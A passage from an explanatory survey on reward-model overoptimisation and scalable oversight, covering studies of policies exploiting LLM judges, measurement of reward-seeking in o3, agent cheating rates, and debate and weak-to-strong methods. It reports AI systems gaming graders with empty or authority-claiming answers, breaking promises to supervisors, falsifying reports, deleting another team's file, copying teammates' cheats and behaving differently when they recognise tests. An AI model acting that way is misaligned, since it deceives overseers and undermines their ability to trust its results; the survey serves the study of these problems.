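reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. As an illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-N would give the highest quality at a KL divergence of 4, with N at about 150. The whole gain would disappear at a divergence of 16, but reaching that would take about 24 million samples.

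Best-of-N moves the policy away from its starting point slowly, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence to reach the same improvement and the same overoptimisation, but developers can keep training for much longer. Larger policies improved less when optimised against the proxy, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller policies.

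Later studies have found similar patterns with other methods and models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. These methods still overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't help, and may have made overoptimisation worse.

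*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data. If a reward model learns from M comparisons, and the policy may move a KL distance of K, performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

When K is small, more optimisation helps. Once K is large compared with log M, only more data helps, and not by much. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises performance by about 41%. The formula very closely fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. But it leaves out constant factors, so a developer can't use it to work out exactly when to stop.

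All three studies used a model to measure real quality, so they would miss any error this model shares with the proxy. Their curves also describe averages and don't show which of a judge's mistakes a policy will exploit.

### Which mistakes a policy finds

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict this before training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from a language model that compared each answer with a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept text that contains no answer, like stray punctuation or a bare claim to be correct. The study covers 14 such patterns.

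Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get the pattern's *exposure*. Each training step used 256 answers, so 256 times this product is the number of rewards the pattern can expect per step. These are the figures for two of their runs:

| Run | Pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Expected rewards per step |
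|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of special authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| A | Unsupported claim of correctness | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| B | Unsupported claim of correctness | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| B | Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

In both runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. In run A, the judge accepted that pattern less often than the other one, and in run B, the policy wrote it less often.

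The untrained policy produced such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. To study them, the researchers planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with the patterns. In the main experiment, each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so every pattern was rare in one version and common in another.

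They did 36 main runs with seven judges, including three runs without planted patterns, and recorded the exposures before training. They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge became at least five percentage points more common, at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12. The pattern the judge accepted most often was first in six, and the pattern the policy wrote most often was first in two.

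Exposure also predicted when a pattern took off. In the main runs, this happened after the policy had collected between about 230 and 800 rewards for the pattern, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step took off in those runs.

Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens afterwards. In six of the study's runs, including some outside the main 36, a second pattern became common later, and the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most answers in a group use the same trick, a different one gets a positive advantage only if the judge accepts it more often.

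A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of how safe it was to train against. Fine-tuning one judge raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but the fine-tuned version accepted two of the empty patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard questions, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

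### Why hard questions are riskier

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether the questions were hard or easy. The policy had originally solved the hard questions once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy ones five to seven times. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard questions but not on the easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse.

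GRPO's comparison within each group probably explains this. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability b, and accepts a share q of all the answers in a group, the pattern's average advantage is roughly

(b − q) / √(q(1 − q))

A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time would have an advantage of about +0.98 on hard questions, because early in training the vulnerable judges accepted only about 21% of answers to them. On easy questions, they accepted about 64%, so the pattern would do slightly worse than the average answer, with an advantage of about −0.06, and training would make it a little less common.

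The same judge can therefore be safe to train against on school arithmetic and unsafe on olympiad problems, even if it makes the same number of mistakes on both. But the hard and easy questions came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect.

The evidence comes from one very small policy, trained on short answers with 14 known patterns. In the main runs, planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, which is far from normal practice. Six further runs had only two planted patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure gave the correct prediction in all six. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. A larger policy could invent tricks that nobody has listed. A policy that writes proofs is more likely to learn to hide a gap persuasively than to answer with stray punctuation.

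### Learning what the grader wants

A policy can learn all these tricks without representing the grader. But a capable model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

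The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Python treats both kinds of quotation mark the same way, so if the first copy uses more double quotation marks than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

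Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, each trained to please either the grader, the users or the company's leaders. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but it was less reliable for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, at four stages of its reinforcement learning.

On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four tests used throughout the study, but results were mixed on the other two.

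Another experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but by far the less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only under the first belief would have thought training had made it more trustworthy. The 87% was close to the late model's rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

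Training that rewards hacking seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift toward the grader's preferences. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that others had trained to hack its rewards. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for it to develop, or the effect may depend on some other feature of o3's training. Testing several open models with different amounts of training would help settle this.

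More varied training could plausibly lead to more reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader checks. Suppose a developer spreads 100,000 attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn a reward, while reward-seeking has 100,000. With 10,000 kinds of task, the trick has only ten chances, while reward-seeking still has 100,000.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts very rare. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that this result depends on whether what a model learns on one task carries over to other tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common in training. Its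 measurements are meant to help researchers test arguments like this one.

However, training would have just as many chances to reinforce a habit of honestly trying to do each task. Honest effort and reward-seeking earn different rewards only when the judge makes a mistake, so reward-seeking should gain most from tasks with unreliable judges. This is a good reason to worry about using current judges to train models on research proofs and treatment plans.

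### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
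| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a scorer. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The large gap between developers suggests that their choices matter a lot, though the test can't show which ones.

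Results also depend heavily on the situation. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found cheating in all of its capability tests, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models examined in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, and that GPT-5.4 had a rate of 14.1%.

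*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that learned at the start that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate cheat, 94% of agents cheated too if the cheat had been accepted, and 34% did even if an AI reviewer had rejected it.

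Nobody was training these agents during the experiment, so they were copying what they saw. But the results suggest that a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat often when it has evidence that cheating gets accepted. They also suggest that catching a cheat isn't enough to stop other agents from copying it if they can still read it.

A low rate can also mislead if a model recognises the test. A reward-seeking model that expects the graders to penalise cheating would score well on a test like Gray Swan's. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models choosing the users' preference over the grader's because they suspected the test rewarded that choice.

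### Disagreement about the danger

In November 2026, Paul Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for readers at Anthropic, evhub (2025) is more positive about current language models. evhub considers most of them "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Gray Swan's figures for the best models fit that assessment of current models.

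Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good behaviour. OpenAI found that training a model on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness improved its results on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien repeated this on the open model GPT-OSS-20B in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). The improvement extended to subjects outside the training data, and the model became harder to push into a harmful persona. The effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect this is because their training data was not good enough and newer models had less room to improve.

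Today's low cheating rates support the view that the problem is manageable when graders can recognise the behaviour they want. But Christiano warns about models that become better at finding a grader's mistakes than their developers are at noticing them. The low rates provide little evidence about that risk, because testers can count only the cheating they detect.

### Stronger judges and better audits

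Better judges help. For example, training on rubrics with a stronger judge produced far fewer wrong credits. But a larger judge isn't necessarily safer. The smallest judge that Lyu and colleagues tested, xVerify, has half a billion parameters and is trained specifically to compare answers. It accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. The largest, with 35 billion parameters, accepted one meaningless pattern on about 85% of problems.

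Blocking a known trick may not help for long. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited another pattern, only 10 training steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and this didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first. Exposure predicted the outcome in three of the four runs.

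An audit based on exposure is therefore more useful than a list of the judge's mistakes, because it shows which mistakes to fix first. Measuring how often the policy writes each pattern also took only 4,000 sample answers, about 5% of the number in one training run. But a sample of that size would probably miss a trick that the policy uses once in 100,000 attempts, even though the trick would come up about 1,000 times in a run of 100 million attempts. An audit also needs a list of patterns to look for, and nobody has a complete list of the ways in which an unsound argument in a long proof can look convincing.

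Changing the form of the judgement can also help. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation on its own, the model learned to produce alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Having the judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better. The training also had to include targets without hidden bad behaviour, because without them the model raised too many false alarms.

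### Limits on drift and held-out judges

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from the original one:

reward − λ · KL

This penalty is meant to keep the policy close to answers like those the judge was trained on. But in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. One likely reason is that the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, whatever the cause. If a right answer and an exploit start out equally probable and get the same score from the judge, they also get the same penalty. The penalty then slows useful learning as much as it slows hacking, and a developer could get a similar result by stopping training earlier.

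As in the rubric experiments, a developer can't tell from the training judge's score when to stop training. But the developer can see when that score starts to diverge from the score of a *held-out judge*, which grades some of the answers but never supplies the reward.

A held-out judge gets less reliable the more developers use it to choose between models. If they train 100 versions of a model and release the one with the highest held-out score, they are applying best-of-N selection to that judge's scores, and its errors influence the choice. This exploits the judge's errors much less than training on its scores directly, but developers should still reserve some tests for a final check.

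The held-out judge must also be right where the training judge is wrong, which is unlikely if both come from similar models. If the two judges disagree about a proof, a specialist can settle it by reading the disputed step, but if both accept the same false step, their scores give no one a reason to check it.

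## Can a judge be trained for answers that no person can check?

The judges described so far all started from labels that somebody could check. Even DeepSeekMath-V2, which labeled its own proofs in the last two rounds of training, had first learned from experts' scores. When answers go beyond what any expert can assess, a judge needs some other evidence. Yang and colleagues argue that the important thing about a reward is what makes it trustworthy once a model trains on it, not whether it is automatic. The main proposals rely on different kinds of evidence:

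| Proposal | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Train the judge on easier questions | People's labels for those questions |
| Let a weak judge teach a stronger one | The weak judge's labels and what the stronger model already knows |
| Have models criticise or debate an answer | A person's check of the disputed points |
| Train the policy to write checkable answers | Answer keys for the training problems |
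| Reward agreement or confidence | The model's own answers |
| Hide a fact in the task | The record of what was hidden |

Researchers can't directly test a judge on answers that nobody can check, so they use questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judge. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of this, called *sandwiching*. Non-experts judge a model that is better than they are but worse than experts, and researchers then check the non-experts' judgments against the experts' answers.

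### From easy problems to hard ones

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a judge on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, then used it on all five levels. Their preferred method was a weighted vote, which adds up the judge's scores for all solutions with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If five solutions scoring 0.2 each give one answer and two scoring 0.9 each give another, the first answer wins a plain majority vote, but the second wins the weighted vote by 1.8 to 1.0.

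A model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5% of 500 test problems when the judge helped choose among 1,024 solutions. A majority vote among 256 solutions reached at most 46.4%, even when the model had trained on all five levels. The judge's advantage over a majority vote was larger on the harder problems.

Using the judge to train a policy was less successful. These are results for a model with seven billion parameters:

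| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then PPO, rewarding final answers to easy problems | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Then PPO, using the judge on easy and hard problems | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Then repeated DPO, using the judge on easy and hard problems | 49.6% | 10.7% |

PPO is an older method related to GRPO. The largest improvement on hard problems was only 1.1 points, or about three problems out of 262. Training on hard problems with DPO made the model worse at them. So this judge was useful for choosing answers, but there is little evidence that training with it could help a model solve harder problems.

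One objection is that solutions to hard problems can go wrong in ways that solutions to easy ones don't. Sun and colleagues reply that a judge can often check long solutions one step at a time, and each step may be no harder than those in easy problems. That is plausible for school competitions but less so for research. A leading process reward model did far worse on Hard2Verify's olympiad-level proofs than on an older, easier test.

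Two later studies of models that solve problems, rather than judge solutions, suggest that imitating easy solutions isn't enough to prepare a model for harder problems, though their main findings seem to disagree. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that training on only easy or only hard examples fails to carry over to other levels. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) finds that training on easy cases, such as three-step plans, helps with harder ones, such as five-step plans. The one exception was plain fine-tuning on examples, which is the method used in the first study.

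### A weak teacher and a strong student

Another proposal accepts that the labels for hard questions will contain mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small language model stand in for the human judge. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels. The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

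PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

A strong student may not simply copy the teacher's mistakes, because it may already represent, for example, whether a program does what the user asked. In that case, it needs the labels only to learn to report this. When a teacher at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a term to the loss that encourages confident predictions.

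However, the results were particularly poor for reward modelling, the task closest to judging answers. Burns and colleagues also point out that the experiment may be too easy, for two reasons. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could learn to imitate their mistakes even when it could give the correct answer. And GPT-4 was trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks, but a future model would have no examples of superhuman judgements to learn from.

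The kind of mistake the teacher makes also matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's error and concludes that the teacher must be accurate and its confidence must reflect how likely it is to be right. Training must also stop before the student fits the teacher's mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that confidently wrong labels can ruin the student's training when the questions differ from those the teacher learned on. Hard questions are likely to produce such labels.

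In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, shows how a student can detect its teacher's mistakes. It uses the strong model's internal representations to find similar examples and checks whether they have the same label. A label that differs from those of similar examples is probably wrong. The method combines this check with other signals and trains on the better half of the examples.

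The agents could submit unlimited attempts, and each time they received a score calculated from the correct labels. The 0.97 therefore comes partly from selecting methods by their scores on the test itself. A developer would not have such scores for answers that nobody can check. Tests on new data are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that in those tests the best method reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse.

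A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 gained only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the agents' best method may not have been tested at that scale. Some agents also cheated, including one that ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right.

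### Critiques and debate

Models can also help people judge answers. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critique. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) applied the same idea to bugs in code. As with security flaws, the person then only has to confirm each mistake the model points out.

A single critic can mislead a judge, so debate adds an opponent. Suppose a proof has 1,024 steps and one is false. One model defends the proof and states exactly what the proof has established by the halfway point. The other model picks the half it claims contains the mistake. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten rounds only one step is left. A judge who could never follow the whole proof may be able to check that step. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, both models do best by being honest.

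Experiments give debate some support. Khan and colleagues (2024) trained debaters only to persuade, without telling them the right answers, and this helped both people and weaker models judge correctly. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. Most of these tests were about stories that the judge couldn't read in full, so a debater could settle a dispute with a quotation. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried mathematics, code and logic. Debate generally worked better than having one model argue for an answer, especially when debaters could choose their side.

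The main objection is the *obfuscated arguments* problem. A dishonest debater may build an argument from many plausible steps so that nobody, including its opponent, can tell which one is false. Even if the opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong, it may have to guess where the mistake is. With 1,024 steps, a random guess is right about 0.1% of the time, so the dishonest debater nearly always wins.

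In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed an answer called *prover-estimator debate*. One model breaks the argument into smaller claims, and the other gives each claim a probability. The second model can then express doubt about the whole argument without knowing which claim is false. Their guarantee holds only if small changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion, and a proof that depends on every step may not meet this condition.

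Recchia and colleagues also warn that a model may have learned more than it can explain. It might correctly predict the next word of a document from thousands of faint patterns, even though a different word would be easier to defend. An experienced doctor may likewise sense that a patient is too frail for a drug without being able to say why. In a debate, a worse plan could win because the argument for it is clearer.

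To find out whether debaters win by identifying real mistakes, researchers need to know where the mistakes are. *FindTheFlaws* provides long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban. Experts either confirmed each solution or marked its errors. Models that do badly on one of these datasets can act as judges of stronger models. On some tasks, experts did better than the best models of the time, so researchers could use their labels to find what a model had missed.

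### Answers written to be checked

A developer can train the policy to write answers that a weak judge can follow, instead of improving the judge. In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong but untrusted prover has to convince a weaker, trusted verifier. The goal is a verifier that some prover can convince of every right answer and that no prover can convince of a wrong one.

Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried this with grade-school mathematics, as Recchia and colleagues recount. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions, and a "sneaky" one for flawed solutions that looked convincing. As the verifier learned to tell them apart, the sneaky prover had to hide its mistakes better, which gave the verifier harder examples. The helpful prover solved somewhat fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, but its solutions were easier to check.

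The sneaky prover supplies the kind of bad answer that contrastive training needs. However, someone must know which solutions are flawed. This is easy in school mathematics because there is an answer key. For problems without one, the developer has to hope that the verifier and the clear style carry over from easier work. Recchia and colleagues also expect solutions to become harder for people to follow as problems get harder, and a helpful prover might then start using misleading arguments too.

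A small loss of accuracy seems acceptable when the alternative is an answer nobody can trust. But some correct answers may have no short explanation. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, could be easy for a computer to check but far too long for a person to read.

### Rewards from the model's own answers

*Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), a 2025 method that Yang and colleagues describe, needs neither labels nor a judge. The policy answers a question several times, and the most common answer serves as the answer key. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't.

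Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, but four of the policy's eight attempts give 12. GRPO would then calculate these advantages:

| Answer | Attempts | Advantage with an answer key | Advantage with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | −0.77 | +1.00 |
| 15 (right) | 3 | +1.29 | −1.00 |
| 18 | 1 | −0.77 | −1.00 |

If each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, the share of attempts that give 12 rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and then 94%, while the share that give 15 falls from 37.5% to about 4%. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.94, so the training curve looks like steady progress.

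When the most common answer is right, the same process lets TTRL make the model more reliable. On very hard problems, though, the right answer is rarely the most common one. A plain vote also needs answers that match exactly, which two treatment plans or prose proofs almost never do. Some methods group answers by meaning instead, but two proofs with similar meanings can differ in a step that determines whether they are correct.

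Other methods reward confidence. One version uses the log of the probability that the policy gave to its own answer:

r(x, y) = log π(y | x)

This is the language model's own energy with the sign reversed, so it also favours popular misconceptions. Yang and colleagues explain that such rewards help when the model already assigns a fair amount of probability to good answers and is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Both kinds of reward often improve results at first and then make them worse, as the model becomes more certain without becoming more accurate.

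Developers have tried to stop a wrong majority answer from displacing the right one. One method compares the answers a model gives when the same question is worded differently. This would catch a mistake caused by the wording, but not one the model makes with every wording. Another method checks whether the right answer is disappearing from the votes, but it relies on a guess about which answer is right.

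Similar problems arise when a model judges its own answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that such a model grades itself more and more generously unless developers stabilise its training. Yang and colleagues describe a system called SPELL, whose verifier could end up marking every answer correct if it learned only from its own majority votes. Its developers prevented this by also testing the verifier on questions that a rule can check. Yang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a policy was trained against a judge that had no reference answers. The policy's wrong answers became more convincing but no more accurate, and they also fooled judges from other model families.

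In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with very little data, noisy rewards or rewards like those above. They suggest that a reward that quickly reaches its maximum is a warning sign, because the models had then mostly memorised. When models learned something that carried over to new problems, the reward and their real performance rose together for a long time. Training on written-out reasoning beforehand helped a small Llama model learn in all three settings, where it had previously failed.

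### Hiding a fact in the task

In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) change the task so that it contains something to check. In their game, five copies of a model summarise the same report, but one, the spy, receives it with 20% of the text missing. All five then read the summaries and vote on which one the spy wrote. The program that runs the game chose the spy, so it can mark every vote as right or wrong without assessing the quality of the summaries.

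The votes also determine the rewards for the summaries. If the spy receives m_s votes, player j receives m_j, and the four ordinary players receive m̄ on average, then

spy's reward = −β(m_s − m̄)

player j's reward = (β/4)(m_s − m̄) − λ(m_j − m̄)

where β and λ set the strength of the two terms. With both equal to 1, suppose the spy gets three votes and one ordinary player gets two. The spy's reward is −2.5, the suspected player's is about −0.9, and the other three each get about 1.1. The rewards add up to zero, so a player gains by writing a better summary than the others.

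Wang and colleagues also used the game for stories and mathematics. Ten doctoral students ranked stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the game-trained model's stories to the original model's 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on another. In 48–49% of comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the game-trained model's stories to those of a model trained with GPT-4o and rubrics. The game therefore did about as well as the rubrics and saved roughly $900 in judging costs.

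When the researchers trained only the players, accuracy on MATH-500 stopped improving at about 72%, compared with 79.5% for the full method, which also trains the voters. Skills didn't always carry over between tasks. GPT-4o preferred stories by the model trained on mathematics to those by the untrained model only 41% of the time.

Only the voters' reward is fully checkable, however. The writers' reward still depends on a learned judge, and the hidden fact is used to train that judge. What the judge learns also depends on what is hidden. If one model plans the ulcer patient's treatment without seeing the kidney test, the others can learn to notice plans that ignore it. But if all five models share a false belief about blood thinners, none of their plans will stand out for relying on it. They would also miss a false lemma in a proof if every copy accepted it.

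### Using a few expert reviews

Some answers are too numerous rather than too difficult for experts to check. A judge can then decide which ones deserve their time. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, want such a judge to keep nearly all the right solutions and, subject to that, reject as many wrong ones as possible. As before, let p be the share of solutions that are right, and let the judge accept a share a of right ones and b of wrong ones. The number of solutions an expert must read to find one that is right is

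1 + (1 − p)b / (pa)

The OSVerify system splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and has a model look for possible errors in each. A second model then decides whether each reported error is real and serious enough to reject the solution. Judging one reported error was much easier than judging a whole solution, which is also why DeepSeek's meta-verifier was useful.

The table shows how many wrong solutions each method rejected when it had to keep 95% of the right ones. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model chosen to imitate problems beyond a judge's ability. The number of reviews assumes that one solution in 100 is right:

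| Method | Putnam problems: wrong solutions rejected | Reviews per right solution | First Proof problems: wrong solutions rejected | Reviews per right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes on the whole solution | 38.4% | 65 | 35.9% | 68 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 32 | 58.0% | 45 |
| OSVerify, with extra training | 89.6% | 12 | 62.3% | 40 |

Extra training helped much less on the research problems, which were not in the training data. Still, when Nie and colleagues used OSVerify to review 11 OpenAI preprints, it found mistakes in all of them. It also helped another system resolve three open conjectures connected with the Langlands program, a major area of modern mathematics. Experts confirmed the proofs.

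In the benchmark tests, the researchers knew which solutions were right, so they could set the judge's threshold to keep 95% of them. In practice, a developer would need solutions known to be right to set it. To be 95% confident that the judge rejects fewer than 5% of right solutions, the developer would have to test it on at least 59 right solutions and see it accept them all. If one solution in 100 is right, finding those 59 would take about 5,900 expert reviews. When no expert can tell which solutions are right, the developer has to set the threshold using easier problems, and nobody can confirm that it still works on the hard ones.
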